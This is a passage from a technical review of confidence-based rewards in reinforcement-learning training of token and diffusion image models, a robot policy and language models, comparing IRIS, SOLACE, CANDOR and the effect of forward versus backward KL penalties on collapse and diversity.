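In this comparison, forward KL worked better for one image model under one training setup. The four automatic scores were all computed on the same images from the same training runs, so they are not four separate experiments. Establishing a general advantage would require repeating the runs with different random seeds, tuning each reward separately and trying other models. The language results are also weak support, because they concern using high certainty to pick correct answers, and a measure that does this well could still be poor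 at using low certainty to pick attractive images. The language results are also mixed, since *No Free Lunch* found that the entropy reward did much better than self-certainty on Qwen3.

Some evidence also suggests that entropy should go down in image generation. *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Janus-Pro-7B before and after T2I-R1 training. Adding text descriptions widened the range of image-token entropy, and training on outside rewards then narrowed and lowered it. Images with higher entropy tended to earn lower rewards, especially when entropy varied a lot between images made from the same description. Descriptions with lower entropy also led to better images, at least among the stable cases selected for this analysis.

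*ScalingAR* supports the same conclusion without any training. It stops generating an image partway through if the model's confidence, based on entropy and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, stays low compared with other attempts. This and an automatic adjustment of how strongly the prompt guides the image together raised Janus-Pro-1B's GenEval score from 0.73 to 0.77.

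Entropy and self-certainty can fall together, so these findings need not contradict IRIS. In the earlier four-token example, both fall when the distribution moves from an even split between two tokens to one token with 97% probability. Training on outside rewards may similarly lead an image model to give more probability to both its most likely options and its least likely ones.

If so, it would explain why the entropy version of IRIS did worse. Lowering self-certainty would move the model in the same direction as outside rewards, while raising entropy would move it in the opposite direction. Whether less confident models make better images would then depend on how confidence is measured. This remains a guess, because the two groups measured different quantities, mostly in models of different sizes. Recording both quantities during one training run would be an easy way to test it.

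Song and colleagues built a training method, EG-GRPO, on their findings. It excludes the most certain 20% of tokens from reward updates and adds a bonus to the advantage of the most uncertain 50%. It raised the colour score on T2I-CompBench from 82.6 to 84.1. This improvement is weaker evidence about entropy than the correlations are, because the bonus depends on the entropy at a position and not on which token the model samples there. The bonus therefore acts much like a baseline, which leaves the expected update unchanged.

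### Why group comparison helps, and for how long

Differentiating negative self-certainty directly would pull an image model toward noise, because it raises the probability of every very unlikely token. For any one patch, nearly all of Janus-Pro's 16,384 image tokens are wrong, and the gradient on each one's logit would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Under GRPO with an advantage of one, the gradient for an unsampled token with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is about 600,000 times smaller.

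GRPO also compares only images the model already makes. A model that produces noise once in a billion images will almost never produce it in a group of eight, so a single update is very unlikely to reinforce it.

But the mix of images the model produces changes during training. Suppose images come in five kinds, each scoring one point higher for uncertainty than the one before, and each stage of training multiplies the odds of each kind relative to the one before it by e³, or about 20.

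| Kind of image | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple | 40% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed | 5% | 68% | 55% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Cluttered | 0.01% | 3% | 44% | 88% | 38% |
| Noise | One in a billion | 0.0005% | 0.2% | 7% | 62% |

After the first stage, training looks successful because most images are detailed. The same reward then makes clutter common, and finally noise. Group comparison slows this drift but does not stop it. Real training would reach noise later than the table shows, because the table follows the expected update, whereas a real update can favour a noisy image only if the group contains one.

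IRIS's experiments support this reading. The version that rewarded uncertainty only on image tokens also used group comparison, but still declined rapidly after 200 steps.

### Do open-ended tasks call for uncertainty?

Chen and colleagues contrast two fields: more confidence improves reasoning in language, and less confidence improves images. The usual way to generalize this is by kind of task. The argument then has these steps:

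1. If a task has one right answer, the outputs a model is more certain of are more often right.
2. If a task has many good outputs, the ones a model is most certain of are generic, and people like them less.
3. The sign of the reward should therefore depend on whether the task is objective or open-ended.

The first premise is often true of a model before training but may stop being true during training. Rewarding certainty in mathematics usually helps at first and then causes collapse, so the claim that objective tasks benefit from rewarding certainty holds only for a while.

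The plain images support the second premise, as does the rapid drop in automatic scores when training rewarded certainty on image tokens. But the premise probably holds only up to a point. An image model can be uncertain because many textures would look right, or because it is failing to form a coherent hand, and only the first kind of uncertainty goes with good images. *ScalingAR* associates pockets of high entropy with badly drawn regions. Chen and colleagues write at one point that moderate confidence gives richer images, which is a weaker claim than saying that less confidence is better.

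Image models built on other principles don't follow a simple rule either. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) improved one by rewarding confidence, while *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) warns that negating that kind of confidence would only reward complexity.

The argument also assumes that a task is one kind or the other. Most of the evidence for IRIS comes from benchmarks with objective checks. GenEval tests whether both requested objects are present and whether, for example, a dog is to the left of a chair. IRIS raised the two-object score from 0.71 to 0.85. If objective requirements called for certainty, rewarding uncertainty should have lowered that score. An image prompt specifies some things and leaves others open, and a reward with a single sign for the whole output can't distinguish between them.

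The text descriptions also benefited from uncertainty, so the dividing line can't be between text and images. The task-based rule can still account for this result, because describing a picture is open-ended and a keyboard photo has many good descriptions. But that doesn't match Chen and colleagues' explanation, which is that uncertain text helps the model explore. A model solving a mathematics problem needs to explore too, and it loses correct minority answers when its samples become alike. If exploration is the reason, the same argument supports some uncertainty in mathematical reasoning, even though the final answer is objective.

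IRIS is therefore good evidence that maximizing certainty is the wrong default for an image model like Janus-Pro. The broader rule, to reward certainty on objective tasks and uncertainty on open-ended ones, is a reasonable first guess, but nobody has tested it by varying only how open-ended the task is in a single model.

### Self-certainty in robot policies

Success in robot control is objective, but there are many ways to achieve it. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded positive self-certainty while fine-tuning a policy for simulated household robots. The policy had learned by imitation and chose among 20 actions, such as moving the base, turning the gripper or picking something up. They fine-tuned it with PPO, using a reward for completing the task, weighted by 10, plus its self-certainty at every step, weighted by 0.1.

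To initialize PPO's value network, their method also has a vision-language model estimate the robot's progress during a brief warm-up. The table gives success rates with each part added separately and with both.

| Task | Task reward only | With self-certainty | With progress estimates | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and pick up an object | 65.2% | 69.2% | 68.0% | 70.7% |
| Find a named object | 85.0% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
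| Find an object by its use | 79.7% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 90.1% |

Self-certainty helped on all three tasks, and in Yong and colleagues' setup the best checkpoint came after about 30 million steps instead of 50 million. The benefits of self-certainty and the progress estimates overlap, since adding the first to the second gained only 0.5 to 2.7 points. The figures for the task reward alone are identical to those Yong and colleagues give for FLaRe, an earlier method, so the comparison may also reflect differences between two groups' training runs.

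The weights understate the confidence reward, because the robot collects it at every step. If the policy gives 97% probability to one action and divides the rest equally, its self-certainty is 3.1 and the reward for that step is 0.31. Ignoring discounting, 32 such steps give as much reward as completing the task. Self-certainty is never negative, so a robot could in principle collect more of it by taking longer. This incentive evidently didn't dominate, since a score that also counts speed rose from 54.7 to 60.4 on the first task.

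Yong and colleagues interpret self-certainty as a sign that the policy's world model is consistent and the task is progressing. But they also describe policies trained on task success alone as indecisive, so a simpler possible explanation is that rewarding certainty makes a policy commit to the right skills when it already has them.

The result is consistent with the rule that objective tasks call for certainty, but it is only weak evidence for the rule because nobody ran the same policy with the sign reversed, and the task reward corrected the policy whenever confident behaviour failed. Yong and colleagues included that reward to keep the policy from becoming confident in mistakes. When they gave self-certainty too much weight, the policy lost what it had learned and its performance collapsed.

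### Can uncertainty run away too?

Rewarding uncertainty creates the same kind of feedback loop as rewarding certainty. Each update makes uncertain outputs more common, so the next group contains even more of them, and the reward again favours the most uncertain. The policy approaches random tokens, where negative self-certainty reaches its maximum of zero, rather than the nearly identical samples that result from rewarding certainty.

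The KL penalty may not prevent this. If the policy became uniform, its divergence from the reference model would be KL(uniform || reference), which equals the reference model's self-certainty c, summed over the whole output. Going from the starting model to pure noise would raise the reward by c and the penalty by βc. With β = 0.01, the gain in reward is 100 times the penalty.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation s, so the comparison becomes c/s against βc. For a fixed s, noise is still better than the starting model whenever s is below 100, which for a 576-token image is a standard deviation of about 0.17 in average self-certainty per token. When a group varies less than that, the policy is protected because it rarely samples noise, not because noise would score badly.

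The published descriptions contain early signs of drift. The instructions ask for about 50 words, but by step 800 two of the three examples run to more than 100. Chen and colleagues present this as emerging long-form reasoning, but the longer texts contain contradictions. For a couch below a potted plant, the step-800 description places the two "underneath one another" and later the plant in front of the couch. Both objects are described as green, then the couch as light brown. The plant has a leafy texture but no visible leaves. The step-400 description is coherent and has the couch below the plant.

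Three examples can't establish a trend, and the 1B model's benchmark scores were still well above their starting level at its best checkpoints. But 800 steps is a short run. At up to eight prompts per step, it covers at most 6,400 prompts, less than one pass through the 6,786 that Song et al. say T2I-R1 trains on. The most stable language run in He et al. lasted about four passes before it collapsed, so a run of similar length would be a fairer test of IRIS.

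A practitioner who watches only for entropy collapse would miss this failure, because entropy would stay high while the images degraded. Longer descriptions, contradictions within them, and falling scores on prompt matching would be better warning signs.

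## Confidence rewards in diffusion and flow image models

Diffusion and flow models start from random noise and turn it into an image over a few dozen steps. During flow model training, an encoder compresses a real image into a grid of numbers z₀, called a latent. The training code mixes the latent with random noise ε to get z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε, where t runs from zero (the clean image) to one (pure noise). The network receives this mixture, t and the prompt, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step opposite to the predicted direction. The network outputs a single direction at each step, so there are no token probabilities from which to compute entropy or self-certainty.

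GRPO also needs random choices whose probabilities it can raise or lower, but a flow model's usual sampler is deterministic after the starting noise is drawn. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by adding fresh noise at every step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images. Each step is then drawn from a probability distribution, but the sampler's settings fix that distribution's spread. A step's entropy is therefore the same however confident the model is, so a confidence reward has to be computed from something else.

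### Rewarding images that are easy to denoise

Kim and Cho's *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (March 2026) introduced SOLACE, which measures confidence by how well the model can remove noise from its own images. One update goes like this:

1. The model generates 16 images for a prompt, each from different starting noise. It takes 10 steps per image instead of the usual 40 to save time.
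2. The method draws eight noise patterns, of which four are random and four are their negatives. Every image gets the same eight.
3. It mixes each pattern into each finished latent at five noise levels, using the same formula as in training, z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.
4. The network predicts a direction v for each mixture. Adding z₀ turns this into an estimate of the noise, ε̂ = v + z₀.
5. At each noise level, the error MSE is the squared difference between ε̂ and ε, averaged over the eight patterns. The confidence score is S = −log(MSE + δ), where δ is a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero.
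6. The method standardizes the scores at each noise level across the batch and averages them over the five levels. GRPO uses the result as the reward.

Halving the error raises S by log 2, or 0.69, whatever the error was to begin with.

This score measures the model's ordinary training error, calculated on its own image instead of a real one, because ε̂ − ε equals v − (ε − z₀). The network's prediction also gives an estimate of the clean image, z_t − tv, whose error is −t times the error in the noise. Recovering the noise well is therefore equivalent to estimating the clean image well from a noisy copy.

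Kim and Cho expected this to reward good images, because the model learned to denoise from real pictures and their captions. As support, they varied the number of sampling steps and the use of classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Confidence and image quality both rose from 10 steps without guidance to 10 steps with it, and rose again at 20 steps with it. But GRPO compares images made with the same settings, and within such a group confidence may not be higher for better images.

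### Reported gains and the blank images

The table gives Kim and Cho's results for four models on GenEval and on text rendering, which measures how closely the words in the picture match the words requested. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model | GenEval, before | GenEval, after | Text rendering, before | Text rendering, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
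| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.1-Dev | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| SDXL | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Text rendering improved on all four models and GenEval on three. But some of the starting scores are suspiciously low, because the same paper gives higher GenEval scores elsewhere. It quotes 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from earlier work and lists 0.55 for SDXL in another table. The main gain, on the Medium model, doesn't have this problem. When 40 people compared that model's images from before and after training, they generally preferred the images made after training for realism and match with the prompt. Automatic scores of human preference barely changed.

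The images also didn't become more alike. Kim and Cho generated 64 images for each of 50 prompts, and the average distance between images from the same prompt was 0.952 before training and 0.955 after.

However, they warn that training on all the denoising steps easily led to blank or textureless images, with confidence rising sharply just before this happened. Generating the training images without guidance also led to such images. They therefore kept guidance on during generation and trained only on the last 60% of the steps, where they found the reward harder to exploit.

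Even with these precautions, the method worked only in a narrow range of settings. Raising the group size from 16 to 32 images left the Medium model at 0.61 on GenEval and 0.51 on text rendering, both below its starting scores. ImageReward, a preference score, fell from 0.84 to 0.16.

Earlier work on diffusion models makes the blank images less surprising. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images that these models give the highest probability density. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density. Across 1,344 faces with different amounts of blur, density had a 97% correlation with the image's information content, measured by compressed file size. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) uses the same relationship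 to control images, treating low probability as a measure of detail.

Ordinary sampling almost never produces these blank images, even though each is more probable than a typical image. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single result of 100 flips is 100 heads, but nearly every actual sequence has around 40 tails. A reward for probability, however, moves the model toward blank images. A suitably weighted denoising error bounds an image's negative log-probability, so SOLACE's score is related to probability density, although it isn't a density itself.

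### Confidence and complexity within a group

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues tested whether this kind of confidence can tell faithful images from unfaithful ones generated from the same prompt. They generated 16 images per test prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and scored each for correctness with the usual GenEval and text-rendering checkers. Among all pairs of images with different correctness scores, they counted how often the higher-scoring image also had higher confidence. An uninformative confidence score would get 50% of the pairs right.

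| Measure | GenEval prompts | Text-rendering prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of confidence with image complexity | −0.75 | −0.74 |
| Share of pairs that confidence ranks correctly | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Here complexity is the logarithm of the image's PNG file size. A correlation of −0.75 means file size alone accounts for over half of the variation in confidence within a group. Confidence therefore mostly measures simplicity, and it ranks correct images above incorrect ones about as often as chance would.

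The prompt hardly affects the confidence score. When Lee and colleagues recalculated confidence with an empty prompt, the new scores had a within-group correlation of 0.999 with the originals. On a fixed set of images, giving the model the prompt lowered its denoising error by only about 2% on average. Differences in texture and background between images change the error much more than that, so they hide the prompt's effect.

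Confidence ranked pairs slightly more accurately under the conditions used in training. With weaker guidance and a separate set of prompts, it ranked 55% of GenEval pairs and 52% of text-rendering pairs correctly, but its correlation with complexity was still about −0.7. A reward like this could help a little at first while steadily favouring simpler pictures.

Lee and colleagues then trained a policy on the confidence score with their own recipe, and it ended below the base model on every metric. The table also includes Kim and Cho's published checkpoint and CANDOR, the reward that Lee and colleagues propose instead.

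| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | Average file size, GenEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.687 | 0.626 | 334 KiB |
| Published SOLACE checkpoint | 0.692 | 0.626 | – |
| Confidence reward, CANDOR's recipe | 0.474 | 0.446 | 213 KiB |
| CANDOR | 0.706 | 0.704 | 374 KiB |

The smaller files confirm that training made the images simpler. On text-rendering prompts, the average size fell even further, from 377 to 203 KiB.

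### Why the published checkpoint didn't collapse

The published SOLACE checkpoint did slightly better than the base model on GenEval, so a confidence reward doesn't always ruin an image model. Kim and Cho reported six-point improvements on GenEval and text rendering, but the new test found only a half-point improvement on GenEval and none on text rendering, while ImageReward fell from 0.91 to 0.86. Part of the difference comes from the base model, which scored 0.65 on GenEval in their tests and 0.687 in the new one.

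It's harder to explain why one policy collapsed and the other didn't. According to Lee and colleagues, the reported settings are the same except for the type of GPU. The two papers do describe some details differently:

- SOLACE uses the same noise patterns for every image, while CANDOR's recipe draws new ones for each. Separate patterns add random error to the comparison, which should weaken the push toward simple images.
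- Kim and Cho's formula divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. CANDOR's recipe divides by the spread across the whole batch, which includes differences between prompts and so is usually larger. This should make updates smaller on average. It may also be a difference only on paper, because both projects build on Flow-GRPO, whose code uses the batch-wide version.

Neither difference is a good explanation, since both should have made a collapse less likely in the run that did collapse.

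Training length is a more promising explanation. Both papers report 2,000 iterations, but the checkpoint's download page, *SD3.5M-SOLACE* by wookiekim, gives no training step. A sister checkpoint, *SD3.5M-SOLACE-on-FlowGRPO-OCR* by wookiekim, is labeled "Final checkpoint, step 333". The 2,000 and the 333 may be the same amount of training in different units, because SOLACE trains on six denoising steps per image and six times 333 is 1,998. If the two groups counted iterations differently, the collapsed policy could have trained about six times as long.

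Chance may also have played a part. The results with larger groups and more denoising steps show that SOLACE is already close to collapse at its default settings, so a small difference in code or random seed could be enough to cause it. Repeating both runs with several seeds and saving intermediate checkpoints would probably settle the question.

### Comparing predictions with and without the prompt

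CANDOR measures how much the prompt helps the model denoise an image. The method adds the same noise to the same latent, runs the network once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and calculates

D = log MSE(∅) − log MSE(c).

The full formula adds δ to both errors, as in SOLACE. D is positive if the prompt reduces the error. Computing D takes no extra network, because classifier-free guidance already requires the model to make predictions without a prompt.

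Suppose a group contains four images. Two of them show what the prompt asked for, so the prompt cuts the denoising error by 20%. The other two ignore the prompt, which then cuts the error by only 5%. One image of each kind has a plain background and the other has a detailed background that doubles both errors. (Real differences are much smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Image | Error without prompt | Error with prompt | Confidence S | Contrast D |
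|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, follows the prompt | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.83 | 0.22 |
| Plain, ignores the prompt | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.66 | 0.05 |
| Detailed, follows the prompt | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.14 | 0.22 |
| Detailed, ignores the prompt | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Confidence ranks both plain images above both detailed ones. In GRPO, the plain image that ignores the prompt gets an advantage of +0.73, and the detailed image that follows the prompt gets −0.73. The contrast gives +1 to the two images that follow the prompt and −1 to the two that don't. Doubling both errors adds log 2 to each term of D, and the subtraction cancels it.

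The logarithm is needed to cancel out complexity. Subtracting the raw errors would give 0.04 for the plain image that follows the prompt and 0.08 for the detailed one, so the detailed image would score higher for being complex. The cancellation assumes that complexity multiplies both errors by the same factor. If a detailed background instead added 0.20 to each error, the plain image's errors would rise to 0.40 and 0.36, and D would fall from 0.22 to 0.11. D's correlation with file size is only about 0.1, so the cancellation works fairly well in practice.

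There is a theoretical reason to expect D to track faithfulness. If the errors were exact negative log-probabilities, their difference would be

log p(image | prompt) − log p(image),

which is the pointwise mutual information between the image and the prompt. It measures how much more probable the image is once one knows the prompt. However, denoising errors only give bounds on these log-probabilities, and the difference between two bounds needn't be close to the difference between the true values. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the connection only as motivation. The idea itself is older. *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment* (2024) used the gap between a model's predictions with and without the prompt to choose images for supervised fine-tuning. CANDOR turns the comparison into a reward for reinforcement learning.

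### What CANDOR improved

In the same test of image pairs, D ranked 60% of GenEval pairs and 63% of text-rendering pairs correctly. These figures stayed the same after Lee and colleagues statistically controlled for file size. Adding S back to D lowered them to 57% and 60%. Replacing the empty prompt with an unrelated one gave 62% and 61%, so the benefit comes from comparing against another prompt, and it matters little which one.

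Training can work with a score that ranks only 60% of pairs correctly if the errors are mostly random, because random errors tend to average out over many groups. SOLACE's errors are a bigger problem because they consistently favour simple images.

Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 iterations with CANDOR as the only reward. Text rendering improved most, from 0.626 to 0.704, and all four human-preference scores in the main comparison also rose. The GenEval gain was small, with scores of 0.715 after 1,040 iterations and 0.706 at the end, and there was no sign of collapse.

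Because D compares predictions with and without the prompt, training on it might only have imitated stronger guidance. Lee and colleagues checked this by testing the base model at five guidance strengths. Its best text-rendering score was 0.644, well below CANDOR's, so guidance can't easily explain the improvement in text rendering. Its best GenEval score was 0.690, only 1.6 points below CANDOR's.

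A policy could also raise D without improving any image by getting worse at denoising without the prompt. Lee and colleagues checked for this by scoring a fixed set of the base model's images before and after training. The error without the prompt fell slightly and the error with the prompt hardly changed, so the gap between the two log errors shrank from 0.020 to 0.017, whereas this exploit would have widened it.

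Lee and colleagues tested CANDOR on only one base model with one training seed, and it requires two runs of the network for each noise pattern instead of one. CANDOR is also much weaker than a reward that checks the target directly. Training on the output of a text-recognition program raised text rendering to 0.92, and training on GenEval's checker raised GenEval to 0.94.

Rewarding pointwise mutual information could also reduce diversity. Averaged over prompts and images, it equals the entropy of the model's images across all prompts minus the average entropy of its images for a single prompt. A policy can raise this average by making images for different prompts easier to tell apart or by making images for the same prompt more alike. None of the eight metrics in the main comparison would detect the second change.

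### Why reversing the sign doesn't help

IRIS rewards low confidence in an image model that uses tokens. Lee and colleagues point out that doing the same with SOLACE, by negating its score, would only reward complex images instead of simple ones. Neither version of the score measures faithfulness to the prompt. Negation would change the score's correlation with complexity from −0.75 to +0.75, and the negated score would rank about 52% of GenEval pairs and 49% of text-rendering pairs correctly. In the four-image example, the detailed image that does not follow the prompt would come first.

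IRIS and SOLACE measure confidence differently, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. IRIS uses self-certainty, which doesn't score the tokens the model samples. SOLACE compares a prediction with the finished image, so it's closer to the average log-probability of those tokens. The models differ too. Chen and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, whose smaller version may have had more to gain from extra detail than Stable Diffusion 3.5.

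In both lines of work, confident images tend to be plain, so IRIS might also reward detail more than faithfulness. Chen and colleagues' results on WISE, which scores consistency with the prompt separately from realism and aesthetic quality, are mixed on this point.

| Model | Consistency, before | Consistency, after IRIS | Aesthetic quality, before | Aesthetic quality, after IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
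| Janus-Pro-1B | 0.242 | 0.318 | 0.379 | 0.545 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.434 | 0.421 | 0.553 | 0.621 |

The larger model's images became more attractive but slightly less faithful, as expected from a reward for detail. The smaller model's images improved in both respects, perhaps because the model also learned to write better descriptions before generating each image.

A contrastive reward would be easier to justify for a token-based model like Janus-Pro. The model can calculate the exact log-probability of an image's tokens with and without the prompt, so the difference would be the pointwise mutual information between prompt and image under that model, not a difference between two bounds. Lee and colleagues cite MIPO, a 2026 method that maximizes this quantity for prompts and responses in language models.

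## The KL penalty that ties the model to its starting point

Besides measuring confidence, KL divergence has a second use in these methods, as a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The fixed distribution is then the starting model's own output distribution, not the uniform one used for self-certainty. The usual penalty is backward KL,

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

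and the alternative is forward KL,

KL(π_ref || π) = Σ π_ref(y) log( π_ref(y) / π(y) ).

The forward KL penalty is, apart from a constant, the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to text sampled from the starting model. Adding it therefore amounts to mixing in some supervised training on that text.

### When the policy drops a peak

Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one of two methods, each with probability 0.5, and training shifts the policy toward the first. The last two columns show how strongly each penalty pushes the second method's logit back up, before multiplying by β. For an output y, this push is π(y) (KL − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))) under the backward penalty and π_ref(y) − π(y) under the forward one.

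| Policy's share for the second method | Backward KL | Forward KL | Backward push | Forward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.198 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.637 | 1.614 | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 0.000001 | 0.693 | 6.215 | 0.000014 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.693 (log 2) | Infinite | 0 | 0.50 |

As the second method disappears, the backward penalty levels off at log 2 and its push fades, while the forward penalty grows without limit.

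With Intuitor's β of 0.005, a policy that drops half of the solutions loses only 0.0035 in reward. The length of the solutions makes no difference, because the policy has to depart from the reference model only where the two methods diverge. The penalty for settling on a single wording is far larger. If a 1,000-token text has a log-probability of −300 under the reference model, a policy that always writes it has a backward KL of 300 and loses 1.5 in reward. The backward penalty therefore preserves variety in wording much more than variety in method, although wording matters less for pass@k.

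*Don't Peek at the Answer* proves that collapsed reasoning incurs a KL penalty proportional to its length. The proof assumes that the collapse changes a constant fraction of the tokens, so it applies when the model settles on a fixed wording but not when it stops using a method.

Forward KL has the opposite weakness. Suppose a policy writes repetitive filler half the time, and the reference model gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If the policy otherwise follows the reference model, the backward KL is 22.3 but the forward KL is only 0.69. Confidence rewards often lead to repetition, so replacing the backward penalty with a forward one could make that failure more likely.

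### The penalty in GRPO code

The direction in a paper's formula may not be the direction that its code uses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, mention that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident. For each sampled token, GRPO computes

ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref / π.

The average of this expression over the policy's tokens is the backward KL. But GRPO code commonly differentiates the expression directly, with the sampled tokens held fixed. The average gradient is then

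−E_π[ ρ ∇ log π ] = −E_ref[ ∇ log π ],

which is the gradient of forward KL for that token position. The penalty's value is backward and its gradient is forward.

This accident does little to preserve a peak that the policy has almost lost. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and one in a million under the policy, it gets a weight of 500,000 when it appears, but it appears in only about one in 125,000 groups of eight samples. If the samples came from the reference model, the token would appear in half of them. The choice of which model to sample from can therefore matter as much as the choice of formula.

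### Tests with outside rewards

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the backward penalty is a main cause of lost diversity. They sampled eight answers per training problem from the starting model to identify the problems it nearly always solved. On those problems, they trained the policy to stay close to stored correct answers, using forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. On the rest, they used a correctness reward and no penalty.

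The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on Bird, a benchmark for writing database queries. Spider tests queries on other databases. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Penalty | Bird, one greedy answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
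| None | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Backward KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

The forward and backward penalties performed almost equally well on the task used for training. On other tasks, the forward penalty did better, by 5 points on Spider and 12.5 in mathematics, where the backward penalty did worse than no penalty. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on mathematics averaged 70.4% pass@k with the forward penalty and 68.0% with the backward one, up from 65.4% before training.

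The direction of KL probably explains only part of this. Jensen–Shannon divergence did about as well as forward KL, even though its penalty for dropping one of two equal peaks is only 0.22, which is smaller than backward KL's. So an unlimited penalty for lost peaks can't be essential.

Li and colleagues also tested divergences that move from backward to forward KL as a parameter α rises. Pass@k on both query benchmarks rose with α, which is better evidence that the direction of the KL matters. But in mathematics, even the version nearest to backward KL averaged 57.9%, over nine points above the ordinary backward penalty. Much of the benefit seems to come from rehearsing stored correct answers to problems the model has already mastered.

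That step also requires an answer key. A trainer using a confidence reward could select problems on which the model's samples agree, but this would train the model on its confident mistakes as well as its correct answers.

*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains diffusion models to match a target distribution instead of maximizing reward. It generates 27 images per prompt and assigns each a target probability q, proportional to an exponential of its reward. The advantage is log(q/p), where p is the policy's share for that image within the group. The fixed target distribution comes from the rewards, so this method does not penalize the policy for leaving the reference model.

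The experiments used FLUX.1-dev with outside rewards and compared TMPO with GRPO methods that had a KL penalty of 0.03. The table shows results when the reward came from GenEval's checker. Variety is the average distance between the features of images generated from the same prompt.

| Model | GenEval | Image variety |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.647 | 0.211 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.943 | 0.201 |
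| MixGRPO | 0.932 | 0.183 |
| TMPO | 0.949 | 0.247 |

TMPO's images were more varied than even the starting model's. The paper credits the mode-covering property of forward KL, since the average of log(q/p) weighted by q is KL(q || p). But the method samples from the policy, not from q. If we ignore clipping and the normalization within groups, the average update is

E_p[ log(q/p) ∇ log p ] = −∇ KL(p || q),

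which lowers backward KL. An image that the policy never produces also gets no correction, however large log(q/p) would be. The extra variety may therefore come mostly from the target, which gives substantial probability to every high-reward image in the group.

No published experiment appears to compare forward and backward penalties under a confidence reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* comes closest. It uses a majority-vote reward and leaves the answer tokens out of the KL penalty, which changes where the penalty applies but not its direction.

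### The objection about reward scale and penalty strength

GX-Chen and colleagues ask what the policy would look like if training solved its objective perfectly. If that policy has only one peak, a better optimizer will just reach it sooner. They argue that whether it has only one peak depends mostly on the size of the rewards, the reference probabilities and β, and much less on the direction of the KL divergence.

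With a backward penalty and a fixed reward, the optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), as in the earlier analysis of sharpening. With a forward penalty, it is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. GX-Chen and colleagues use the backward formula to work through three cases:

- If two outputs are equally probable under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as probable.
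- If two outputs have the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. A rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one. This also holds for the forward penalty.
- If one output has a higher reward and the other a higher reference probability, β decides between them. In their example, the rewards are 1.0 and 0.75 and the reference log-probabilities are −5.95 and −4.05. The preference flips at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. At β = 0.01, the output with the higher reward is about 10¹⁰ times as probable.

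The direction still affects how much of the losing peak remains. In the two-method example, suppose the first method earns a reward of one, the second earns zero, and β is 0.005. The second method then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ at the backward optimum and 0.25% at the forward optimum. Eight samples from either policy would usually show only the first method. But 256 samples from the forward version would include the second method 47% of the time, which could make a real difference to pass@256.

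This arithmetic also reconciles two papers that seem to disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, if the reference model gives every action some probability, the backward optimum does too, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. The proof is correct for fixed rewards, but a probability of 10⁻⁸⁷ is collapse in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more realistic account, in which maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and a KL penalty only opposes it, so the penalty's strength needs careful tuning.

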